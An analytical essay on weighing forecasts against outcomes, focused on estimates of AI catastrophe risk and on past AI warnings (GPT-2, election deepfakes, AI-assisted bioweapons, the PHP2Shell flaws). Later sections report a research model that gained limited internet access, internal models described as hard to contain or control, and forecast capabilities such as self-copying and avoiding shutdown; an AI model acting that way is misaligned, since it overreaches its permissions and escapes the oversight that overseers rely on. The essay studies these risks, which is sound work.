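CDC's no-intervention scenario for Ebola projected 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January 2015, before correcting for unreported cases. The two countries had reported about 18,800 by about that date. This comparison is fairer than setting the corrected projection of 1.4 million against the roughly 28,600 cases reported in the whole epidemic, which would suggest that the response prevented 98% of cases. The 28,600 excludes unreported cases, and it includes cases from Guinea and cases reported after January 2015, since the epidemic lasted into 2016.

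That is still a 29-fold gap, but small changes in behaviour can make a large difference to an epidemic that is growing exponentially. If cases double every 20 days, there are 128 times as many after 140 days. If people become a little more careful and cases double every 30 days, there are only about 25 times as many, which is 80% fewer. Families who stopped washing the bodies of their dead could have had such an effect before any foreign help arrived.

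In Liberia, new Ebola cases were already falling before most of the American treatment units opened. The New York Times reported in 2015 that the 11 units built by the US military had treated only 28 Ebola patients. Those units cannot explain the decline, but earlier treatment units, safer burials and local communities' efforts might.

Treatment beds seem to have mattered more in Sierra Leone. Adam Kucharski and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the extra beds there had prevented about 57,000 cases, including unreported ones, by early February. CDC's scenario without intervention, corrected for unreported cases, had projected only about 19,000 cases in the country by late December. If that estimate of prevented cases is right, CDC's model understated the danger in Sierra Leone far more than the country's reported cases suggested.

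Most of the overall gap probably comes from things people did, if that includes changes in their own behaviour. It is unknown how much of the gap the official response explains.

### Could the quiet World Cup pass these tests?

On the day of the 2026 World Cup final, the CDC said the work that had kept the matches healthy had not drawn the world's attention, "and that was the point". This causal claim implies that more people would have fallen ill without the work.

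The agency's evidence is that its staff set up a website for fans covering 11 health topics, sent recommendations to local epidemiologists and placed health messages on airport monitors. These activities may have been useful, but the list would be the same whether they had prevented a thousand infections or none.

Every host city prepared, so there is no obvious comparison. Monitoring staff found the spike of adenovirus near Seattle, but detecting an outbreak does not by itself stop it. Vaccination and contact tracing do reduce the spread of measles, but CDC gave no estimate of what would have happened without its work, and the assessors in Toronto had already expected any local spread to be limited to short chains of transmission. A quiet summer was the most likely result even with only routine public health services.

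The possible benefit was also limited in most places. If each person with measles infected 0.6 others on average, staff who immediately stopped every chain of transmission would have prevented about 15 further cases for every ten infected visitors. They could have prevented far more in a poorly vaccinated community.

CDC's claim is plausible but still untested. The agency could support it by publishing how many infectious travellers its 20 port health stations identified, and how many of their contacts received preventive treatment or fell ill while isolated. It could also compare host cities with other cities that had similar vaccination coverage and numbers of visitors.

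### Near misses

Sometimes nothing happens because people were lucky. A near miss is an event that came close to causing serious harm but didn't, partly by chance. From the outside, it can look the same as successful prevention, but it should make people less confident in their precautions.

Pieces of insulating foam had come off the space shuttle's fuel tank on many flights without causing a disaster, and NASA's managers came to regard the foam as a maintenance problem. On Columbia's last flight, in 2003, a piece damaged the wing. The shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

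Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this kind of reasoning in experiments published in 2008. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a manager whose decisions about a space mission had led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure, even though only luck separated the near miss from the failure. In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not, apparently because the danger felt smaller.

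An escape can justify some reassurance. If foam strikes are either harmless or each have a 2% chance of destroying the shuttle, ten strikes without a disaster favour the harmless explanation, but only by about 1.2 to 1, because even at 2% there is an 82% chance of surviving all ten. Each strike also shows that foam is still coming off, so someone who had assumed that strikes were rare should become more worried after ten of them.

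In a 2012 paper with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that people took fewer precautions against hurricanes and other hazards when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Either view can be misleading, including for an AI incident that developers contained, unless investigators establish which safeguards worked and what was left to chance.

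Thomas calls the year 2000 problem a near miss, but that term overstates the role of luck for the systems that engineers tested and repaired. It better describes the Down's syndrome screening, where no safeguard caught the error and more women might have received wrong results if one health visitor had been less observant.

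## How likely is an AI catastrophe, and can base rates say?

Informed people disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is improbable, though comparing AI with Zika or swine flu can suggest that it is. Published estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, or do something similarly terrible, range from about 0.1% to well above 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two of the highest. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A group of sceptical forecasters in a 2023 study put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2100 at 0.12%.

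AI researchers as a group are just as divided. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that such wording encourages people to see AI as an existential threat. The wording may have raised the answers, but it can't explain why they differed so much, because it was the same for all 1,321 researchers.

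Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. This agreement adds little evidence, because the models were trained on overlapping collections of human writing, which probably included the survey's results. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

### Extinction, loss of control and misuse

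People disagree partly because they are estimating the probabilities of different events. Extinction means every human dies. Loss of control means AI systems pursue their own aims and people can no longer correct or stop them, though everyone might survive. Mass-casualty misuse means people deliberately use AI to kill many others, for instance by designing a pathogen, while the AI does what its users want. One of these events can lead to another, but their probabilities may be very different.

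The 2023 survey's median of 5% covers extinction and severe disempowerment together, so it is not an estimate of extinction alone. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" that loss of control could happen very soon and be irreversible. By contrast, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

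People who repeat a forecast can get its date wrong as easily as its definition. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans was above 10% "within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) criticised the number for having no data behind it but restated it as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 is about 4%.

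### The 2022 tournament and the search for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute has done the most systematic work on these estimates. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to change each other's minds. About half were experts on particular dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, who have unusually good records on short-range questions. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 0.4%, and the experts' estimates were roughly ten times as high. The forecasting ended that October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

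Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the next project, which looked for the causes of the disagreement. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI read, argued and made forecasts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at the project's funder and by others in the effective altruism movement, which has long worked on risks from AI. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between them does not show how far apart experts usually are.

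At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they moved so little. The later journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), presents the study as exploring the limits of this kind of collaboration.

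Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, not far below the concerned group's 40%. Many sceptics regarded even their low figures for this century as worryingly high.

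The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points, so events before 2030 are unlikely to settle the argument.

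### The newest estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, people in the industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, along with members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's report on the tenth round, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers the benefits of AI instead.

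The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' overall estimates and compares them with forecasts from four leading AI models, which answered a similar question on 10 September. All figures are medians.

| Forecast of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
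| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, overall | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 differ fivefold depending on whether AI progress is slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts answered before 6 October, when OpenAI announced the advances in mathematics that Klainerman discusses, and they might now consider slow progress less likely.

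These figures cover only catastrophes that kill enormous numbers of people. They exclude an AI takeover in which nobody dies, which would have counted as severe disempowerment in the 2023 survey.

Estimates for smaller disasters are much higher, but they also depend on definitions. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, the experts saw a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance overall by then. Experts were much more pessimistic in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses.

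If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks surely overlap, and the list includes inequality and environmental harm, which can do $100 billion of damage without any single event. Even so, these estimates are hard to reconcile with the panel's 16%. The two groups of experts seem to have been estimating very different things.

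### What each reference class yields

In the 2023 study, the two groups started from different reference classes. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Other people compare AI with failed technology scares, past predictions of doom, or technologies that turned out to be deadly.

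| Reference class | What it suggests about AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technology scares | About a 1% chance of extinction, if 100 scares have led to none | The result depends on how many scares are on the list |
| Predictions of human extinction | Very unlikely, since every dated prediction so far has failed | Nobody could have recorded a success |
| Technologies that killed many people, such as cigarettes, cars and leaded petrol | Many deaths are likely, but extinction is not | People choose the examples because they were deadly |
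| Species that met a more capable one | A large chance of extinction, perhaps tens of per cent | Humans were the more capable species in nearly every case |
| Humanity's survival so far | Less than about a 0.1% chance of extinction by 2100 | For almost all of that time there was no AI |

The 1% in the first row comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives 1/102 for 100 independent scares without an extinction. With 1,000 scares it gives 0.1%, so the estimate falls as more old scares are found, even though finding them does not make AI safer. The last row extends the rule-of-three limit for extinction from natural causes, 1 in 67,000 a year, over the 74 years to 2100.

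Cigarettes have killed many millions of people, but over decades, and no technology has yet killed a tenth of humanity within five years. The record of deadly technologies therefore supports the panel's high estimates for smaller disasters better than its estimates for larger ones.

The displaced species are the most alarming comparison, but also the one whose cases are least independent. The loss of mammoths and giant ground sloths is evidence about humans, but a hundred such extinctions are not a hundred independent tests of what greater intelligence does. Many species also survived, some because people wanted to keep them. People also build AI systems and try to control what they do, whereas mammoths had no part in designing the humans who hunted them. Those attempts at control may fail, but we can't estimate how often from the record of extinct mammals.

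Nobody has to pick just one class, but combining them doesn't solve the problem. Suppose someone takes 0.1% from humanity's survival and 50% from displaced species, and decides how far to trust each:

| Weight on displaced species | Combined chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.04% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 5.1% |
| 40% | 20% |

The first row matches the sceptics' final estimate and the last row matches the concerned participants', though neither group calculated its figure this way. The base rates are the same in every row, so the whole difference comes from a judgment about which past cases AI resembles. That judgment has to come from arguments about how AI systems work and what people will do with them, because past frequencies can't supply it.

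Readers who discussed the study on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how to treat such arguments. One suggested that the concerned group relied on long chains of theory because it was predicting a departure from history. Another accepted this but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people who have good forecasting records is a bad sign. That is a reason for caution about both groups' forecasts, because the sceptics also rely on a theory, that a world with far more capable AI will change about as slowly as the world has so far.

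### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine.
2. No suitable reference class exists, so past frequencies cannot supply the probability.
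3. No accepted theory exists from which anyone could calculate it.
4. That leaves personal judgment, and nobody has shown that forecasters can judge risks of this kind well.
5. Governments should therefore not base policy on these probabilities.

The first premise is reasonable, though a forecaster can partly meet it by publishing the reasoning behind a number. The second is largely right, as the weights on displaced species illustrate. On the third, Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, agrees that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely results of AI systems that design better AI systems. But a partial theory can still be useful. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, notes that researchers can study mechanisms and test components even when no historical frequency exists. He also warns against multiplying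 guessed probabilities for each step, because the uncertainties may be linked.

Forecasting scores support the fourth premise. Suppose the true probability of a disaster is 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%. This hundredfold exaggeration adds only about 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every remote danger a hundredfold and still have an excellent record.

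Even people who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe have doubts about their estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

One reply is that governments can't avoid acting on a probability. Suppose a safety regulation is worthwhile under the cost–loss rule when the chance of catastrophe is above 2%. A government that rejects the regulation is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it has never estimated it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks refusing to estimate is neutral, but it doesn't make the estimates any better. A government might also reject the regulation for other reasons, such as doubting that it would work.

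A government also doesn't always need a precise number. The gap between the final estimates in the 2023 study affects the decision only for measures whose cost–loss threshold lies between 0.12% and 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates. This is sound advice, but it doesn't settle whether to adopt costly measures in the disputed range.

Another reply is to forecast intermediate events that people can observe. Harford sees this as an advantage of the institute's AI-model forecasts, which also cover smaller losses of life and money. The panel's implied 16% chance of a harmful event by 2031 is one such forecast, and comparing a set of them with what happens could show whether the panel exaggerates.

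How much this would reveal about extinction risk depends on how the smaller disasters are connected to extinction. The panel most often expected AI disasters to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and neither would be much evidence of whether people can control a far more capable system. Some panellists also thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules in time to prevent a larger one, in which case a decade with many smaller disasters could make extinction less likely.

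Harford makes a different objection, that even an accurate number may not help. A mainframe manufacturer once carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never considered that people would get it from laptops and game consoles. Likewise, a government that knew the chance of an AI catastrophe was 5% still wouldn't know whether to prepare for engineered pathogens or for systems that resist shutdown. Estimates for particular dangers, with and without specific safeguards, would be more useful than a single overall figure.

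### What accuracy on short-range questions shows

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the near-term questions whose outcomes are now known, 38 of the tournament's 172. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

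| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the outcome favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four results gives about 65 to 1 in their favour, but this is valid only if the questions are independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

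Both groups overestimated some technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and much more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world had in 2024. Most individuals also failed to beat a simple algorithm that assumed no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. On such questions, as in Finley's tornado table, people can score well by predicting that nothing will happen.

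Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since then. In spring 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

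In the tournament, the people who were most accurate on short-range questions did not agree about the long-range risks. The correlations between short-range accuracy and views on the various risks were all close to zero. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth premise, since a good record was no guide to whose estimate of extinction to trust. But the support is weak, because there were only 38 questions and the groups of participants differed little in accuracy.

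The AI models' forecasts have the same limitation. In July 2026, a model matched the superforecasters on the institute's test of forecasting skill, so the models' median forecast of a 6% chance of catastrophe by 2050 is worth noting. But the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and no short-range test can show which is right about 2050.

Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated AI progress should raise their forecasts of it. Whether they should also expect more danger depends on why their estimate of danger was low. The sceptics in the 2023 study already saw a 90% chance that very capable AI would arrive by 2100. If the risk depended only on whether such AI arrives, raising that chance to 100% would increase their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

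Earlier arrival probably matters too, because it leaves less time to prepare and more years of exposure before 2100. But even if the sceptics applied the panel's fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress, their estimate would rise to only 0.6%, far below 20%. Most of the gap comes from their beliefs about what capable AI would do and how people would respond, and mathematics test scores are weak evidence about either.

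Rapid AI progress could even lower an estimate of danger. The concerned participants said they would be less worried if METR or a similar group had still not found the dangerous capabilities by 2030, because AI would have improved for years without showing them.

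## AI warnings and their outcomes so far

Nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction by 2100, but some warnings of nearer and smaller harms from AI are now old enough to judge. The table lists four of them alongside the best-known warning of extinction.

| Warning | Deadline | Confidence | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could use the language model GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse (2019) | None | "Could" | Little known misuse of GPT-2, but plenty of later models |
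| Deepfakes would sway or even decide elections | The elections of 2024 | Often high, seldom a number | Many fakes, but no known case of one deciding an election |
| AI would supply the missing knowledge for large biological attacks (2023) | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | "Substantial risk" | No known attack of this kind, and mixed results in trials |
| Hackers would break into websites en masse through flaws in PHP (2026) | Minutes or days after 21 October | Often close to certainty | 25 servers known to have fallen |
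| AI could cause human extinction (2023) | None | None stated | Too early to say |

This is a hand-picked list, so the share that came true is not a base rate for AI warnings.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version. The company explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, reporting in *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019) that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

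OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model until November 2019 because of stated concerns about deception and fraud, not catastrophe. Sceptics often cite GPT-2 as a model that its makers thought too dangerous to release and that turned out to be harmless. The delay might explain why little happened before November, but not why little happened afterwards, when anyone could download the full model. OpenAI gave no probability of harm, so nobody can tell whether it exaggerated the danger or the probability was low all along.

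The broader concern proved more accurate. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found 49 sites filled with AI-written articles by May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later. The sites' owners had much better models than GPT-2. Someone who dismissed the warning in 2019 would have been right about GPT-2 but wrong about later models.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many people feared that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images made with AI) would mislead voters. That January, experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation, including AI-made content, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Days later, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell them not to vote in the primary.

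The later counts were small. The Alan Turing Institute, in *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections together. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), found no intent to deceive in half of their cases, which included satire and candidates' own translated speeches. They judged that most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI.

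The claim that deepfakes would decide elections was probably exaggerated. Prevention explains little of why the predicted harm was not observed. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused about 250,000 requests for images of American candidates in the month before the 2024 vote, but other image generators, including the one in Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, had far looser rules. Undetected harm is harder to rule out, because researchers cannot see most private messages, and a count of fakes doesn't measure how many votes they changed.

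In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. People who warned about deepfakes in general were right that the technology could do serious damage, but the most publicised prediction was wrong about who the victims would be.

### Biological weapons

In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that there was a "substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces for large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. Unusually, the warning had a deadline, which passed in July 2026. But it was about what AI would enable people to do, so the absence of an attack doesn't refute it. Better evidence comes from trials that compare people who have AI models with people who don't.

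An early trial, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), found no significant difference between attack plans from teams that used 2023 AI models and plans from teams that didn't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners spent several weeks in a real laboratory, attempting tasks that resembled steps in building a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models and the internet completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 who could use only the internet.

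That negative result is inconclusive because so few people succeeded in either group that the trial would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences could have been due to chance. In another trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners who answered biology problems on a computer were about four times as accurate with AI as without it. AI seems to have helped much more with knowledge than with laboratory work. Both trials tested models that are now well out of date, so they provide little evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

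No single explanation for the absence of an attack fits well. A large attack would have been hard to miss, but a failed attempt could have gone unnoticed. Few people want to carry out such an attack, so one was probably unlikely in any three-year period, whatever AI could do. Prevention may also have contributed. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a beginner make a biological weapon. Nobody has shown that these safeguards stopped an attack. Amodei's claim about what AI would make possible therefore remains unresolved, even though its deadline has passed.

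### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites rely on the programming language PHP. In 2024, researchers found bugs in it that seemed impossible to exploit, so nobody fixed them. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to help turn two of them into working attacks. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, worked for months to get fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them to everyone on 21 October (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*).

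News of PHP2Shell leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before systems were fixed. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*), and Japanese banks and airlines took services offline (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*). The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the next day. But officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen none succeed, and a senior German official said his agency had expected attackers to move much faster.

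By 26 October, the only successful attacks on public record were against decoy servers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* explains that the researcher running the servers had deliberately made them easy targets. By then, two security firms had withdrawn earlier alarms. One of them, Palo Alto Networks, could no longer confirm that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

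The reassurance was premature, because on 25 October researchers at the security company Dream had found traces of a campaign in which attackers used AI and took complete control of 25 servers. *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) reports that these were firewall and management servers running Palo Alto Networks' own software, and that several had links to the US government. The researchers suspected a group connected to China. For a few days, the fourth reading was therefore correct, since harm had occurred but was not yet publicly known. SC Media UK had noted that a successful attack might have gone unreported.

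The feared mass attack did not happen. A month later, *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) still put the count at 25 servers. By comparison, Arghire's *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* reports that more than 22.6 million installations exposed to the internet were potentially vulnerable at the end of October, and that no site using WordPress, the publishing software, had been compromised.

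Whittaker admits expecting a wave of attacks, and attributes its absence to both the secret distribution of fixes and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit. As with the year 2000 problem, it helps to look at the places that prepared less. Millions of servers still lacked the fix at the end of October, and hackers were trying to break into those too. The difficulty of the attack can explain why most of these servers survived, but the fixes can't. Prevention probably mattered most at the large hosts, which would have been the most rewarding targets.

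The security analyst Sanabria wrote in the second week that defenders had "lucked out *SO FAR*", and the luck may not last. At least two security companies had working attacks that they chose not to publish, and one of the attacks reportedly succeeded against standard installations.

Some of the warnings were exaggerated and others were not. On 23 October, a Google analyst said that there was no evidence of successful large-scale attacks, but that limited ones might already have begun and the threat was "viable and very serious" (Greig, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, 2026). Researchers' later findings largely matched this description. The same day, Luitjes (2026), in *I want my Wednesday back*, agreed that the flaws were critical and needed fixing as soon as possible, but complained about companies that had told everyone to do it within 15 minutes.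 That complaint was fair because most administrators could have taken a day without harm, though they could not have known this on 21 October.

The cost–loss rule gives a rough idea of who should have taken a site offline. For a site where a few hours offline cost 1% as much as a break-in, going offline was worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of a break-in by more than one percentage point. A bank that expected skilled attackers could reasonably have expected a reduction that large, but the owner of a small blog probably could not.

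### The charge of crying wolf

Early fears about trains and electricity were of local harm, and there is no sign that respected scientists expected either to wipe out humanity. Victorian doctors worried that the jolting of trains would drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers in the 1880s feared overhead electric wires, which had killed people. Critics of AI warnings often say that every new technology has frightened people. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo, for example, said that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world.

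The warnings about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, are a closer match. In 2008, opponents went to court because they feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly agreed that it was safe. AI researchers have no such agreement about AI, and some of the most cited among them are giving the warnings. They may still be wrong, but a sceptic cannot dismiss them as outsiders who have misunderstood the science.

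Some critics say that people worried about AI have predicted disasters that didn't happen. The journalist Kevin Roose described a "crying wolf problem" in which the public discounts such predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". The usual reply is that hardly anyone made such predictions. Critics seldom quote a prediction whose date has passed. A request for examples on Twitter produced none, although fewer than 10,000 people saw it and many of them probably sympathised with the person asking.

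Two of the documents that critics cite most often, the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and that year's statement on extinction, contain no dated prediction of disaster. The statement, which the Center for AI Safety published and hundreds of researchers and executives signed, is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

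Critics also treat proposed rules as failed predictions. In 2023 the think tank The Future Society proposed outside audits and strict security for models trained with at least 10²³ calculations, and a halt to any that developers could not show to be trustworthy. Meta had already released a model above that limit for anyone to download, and no catastrophe followed. But under the cost–loss rule, people could support the proposal without expecting a catastrophe, as long as they thought the danger was great enough to justify the cost. For models of that size, that judgment now looks mistaken.

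A weakness of the reply is that a warning without a date cannot be proved wrong, and the public has good reason to distrust a danger that forecasters can postpone indefinitely. Some defenders of the warnings concede that the charge of crying wolf will be fair if AI able to disempower humanity has not appeared by about 2035.

Some people have given dates, and their forecasts can fail:

- In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to become smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years. Critics accused him of false alarm within months, but his forecast runs until 2043.
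- In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. That period ends in 2030.
- Marcus Williams's reported 70% forecast of extinction is conditional, so it will go untested if there is regulation or a coordinated slowdown. If there is neither and humanity survives to 2029, the outcome will favour someone who had said 5% by about three to one.

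Some of the dangers have occurred, although the campaign group Pull the Plug claimed that none had. Criminals have used deepfakes to steal millions, and attackers using AI have broken into government-linked servers. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after a research model gained limited internet access.

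### Who gains from a warning

A warning is stronger evidence when the person giving it would have kept quiet if the danger were not real. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a company would warn about its product in 80% of cases where the danger was real and 60% where it was not, because the publicity is useful either way. Its warning is only about 1.3 times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not. An employee who stands to lose money by speaking up might do so in 30% of cases where the danger was real and 5% where it was not. The employee's warning is six times as likely when the danger is real, so it is stronger evidence than the company's, even though the employee is less likely to give one.

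AI companies have incentives both to exaggerate the dangers of their products and to play them down. Calling a system dangerous also makes it sound powerful, which may attract customers and investors, and established companies may be able to afford safety rules that would ruin smaller rivals. But alarming people about your own product is an unusual way to sell it, and it invites restrictions. When Thomas Edison warned Americans about the dangers of electricity in the 1880s, he focused on the alternating current sold by a competitor, not his own direct current.

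Much depends on what a company gives up by issuing a warning. OpenAI gave up little by withholding GPT-2 in 2019 because it was not yet selling access to its language models, and the decision brought it a lot of publicity. A company that withheld its best model today would lose revenue while its competitors caught up.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. According to Axios, both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be solved, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal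 does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

These doubts deserve more weight than an executive's speech about the dangers of AI. The employees have seen the models, and those who own shares would lose money if the companies could not sell the models. But investors can also take the report as evidence that the companies have extraordinary technology, and outsiders cannot inspect unreleased models to check the employees' claims. Published test results or a long and costly delay in releasing a model would be stronger evidence.

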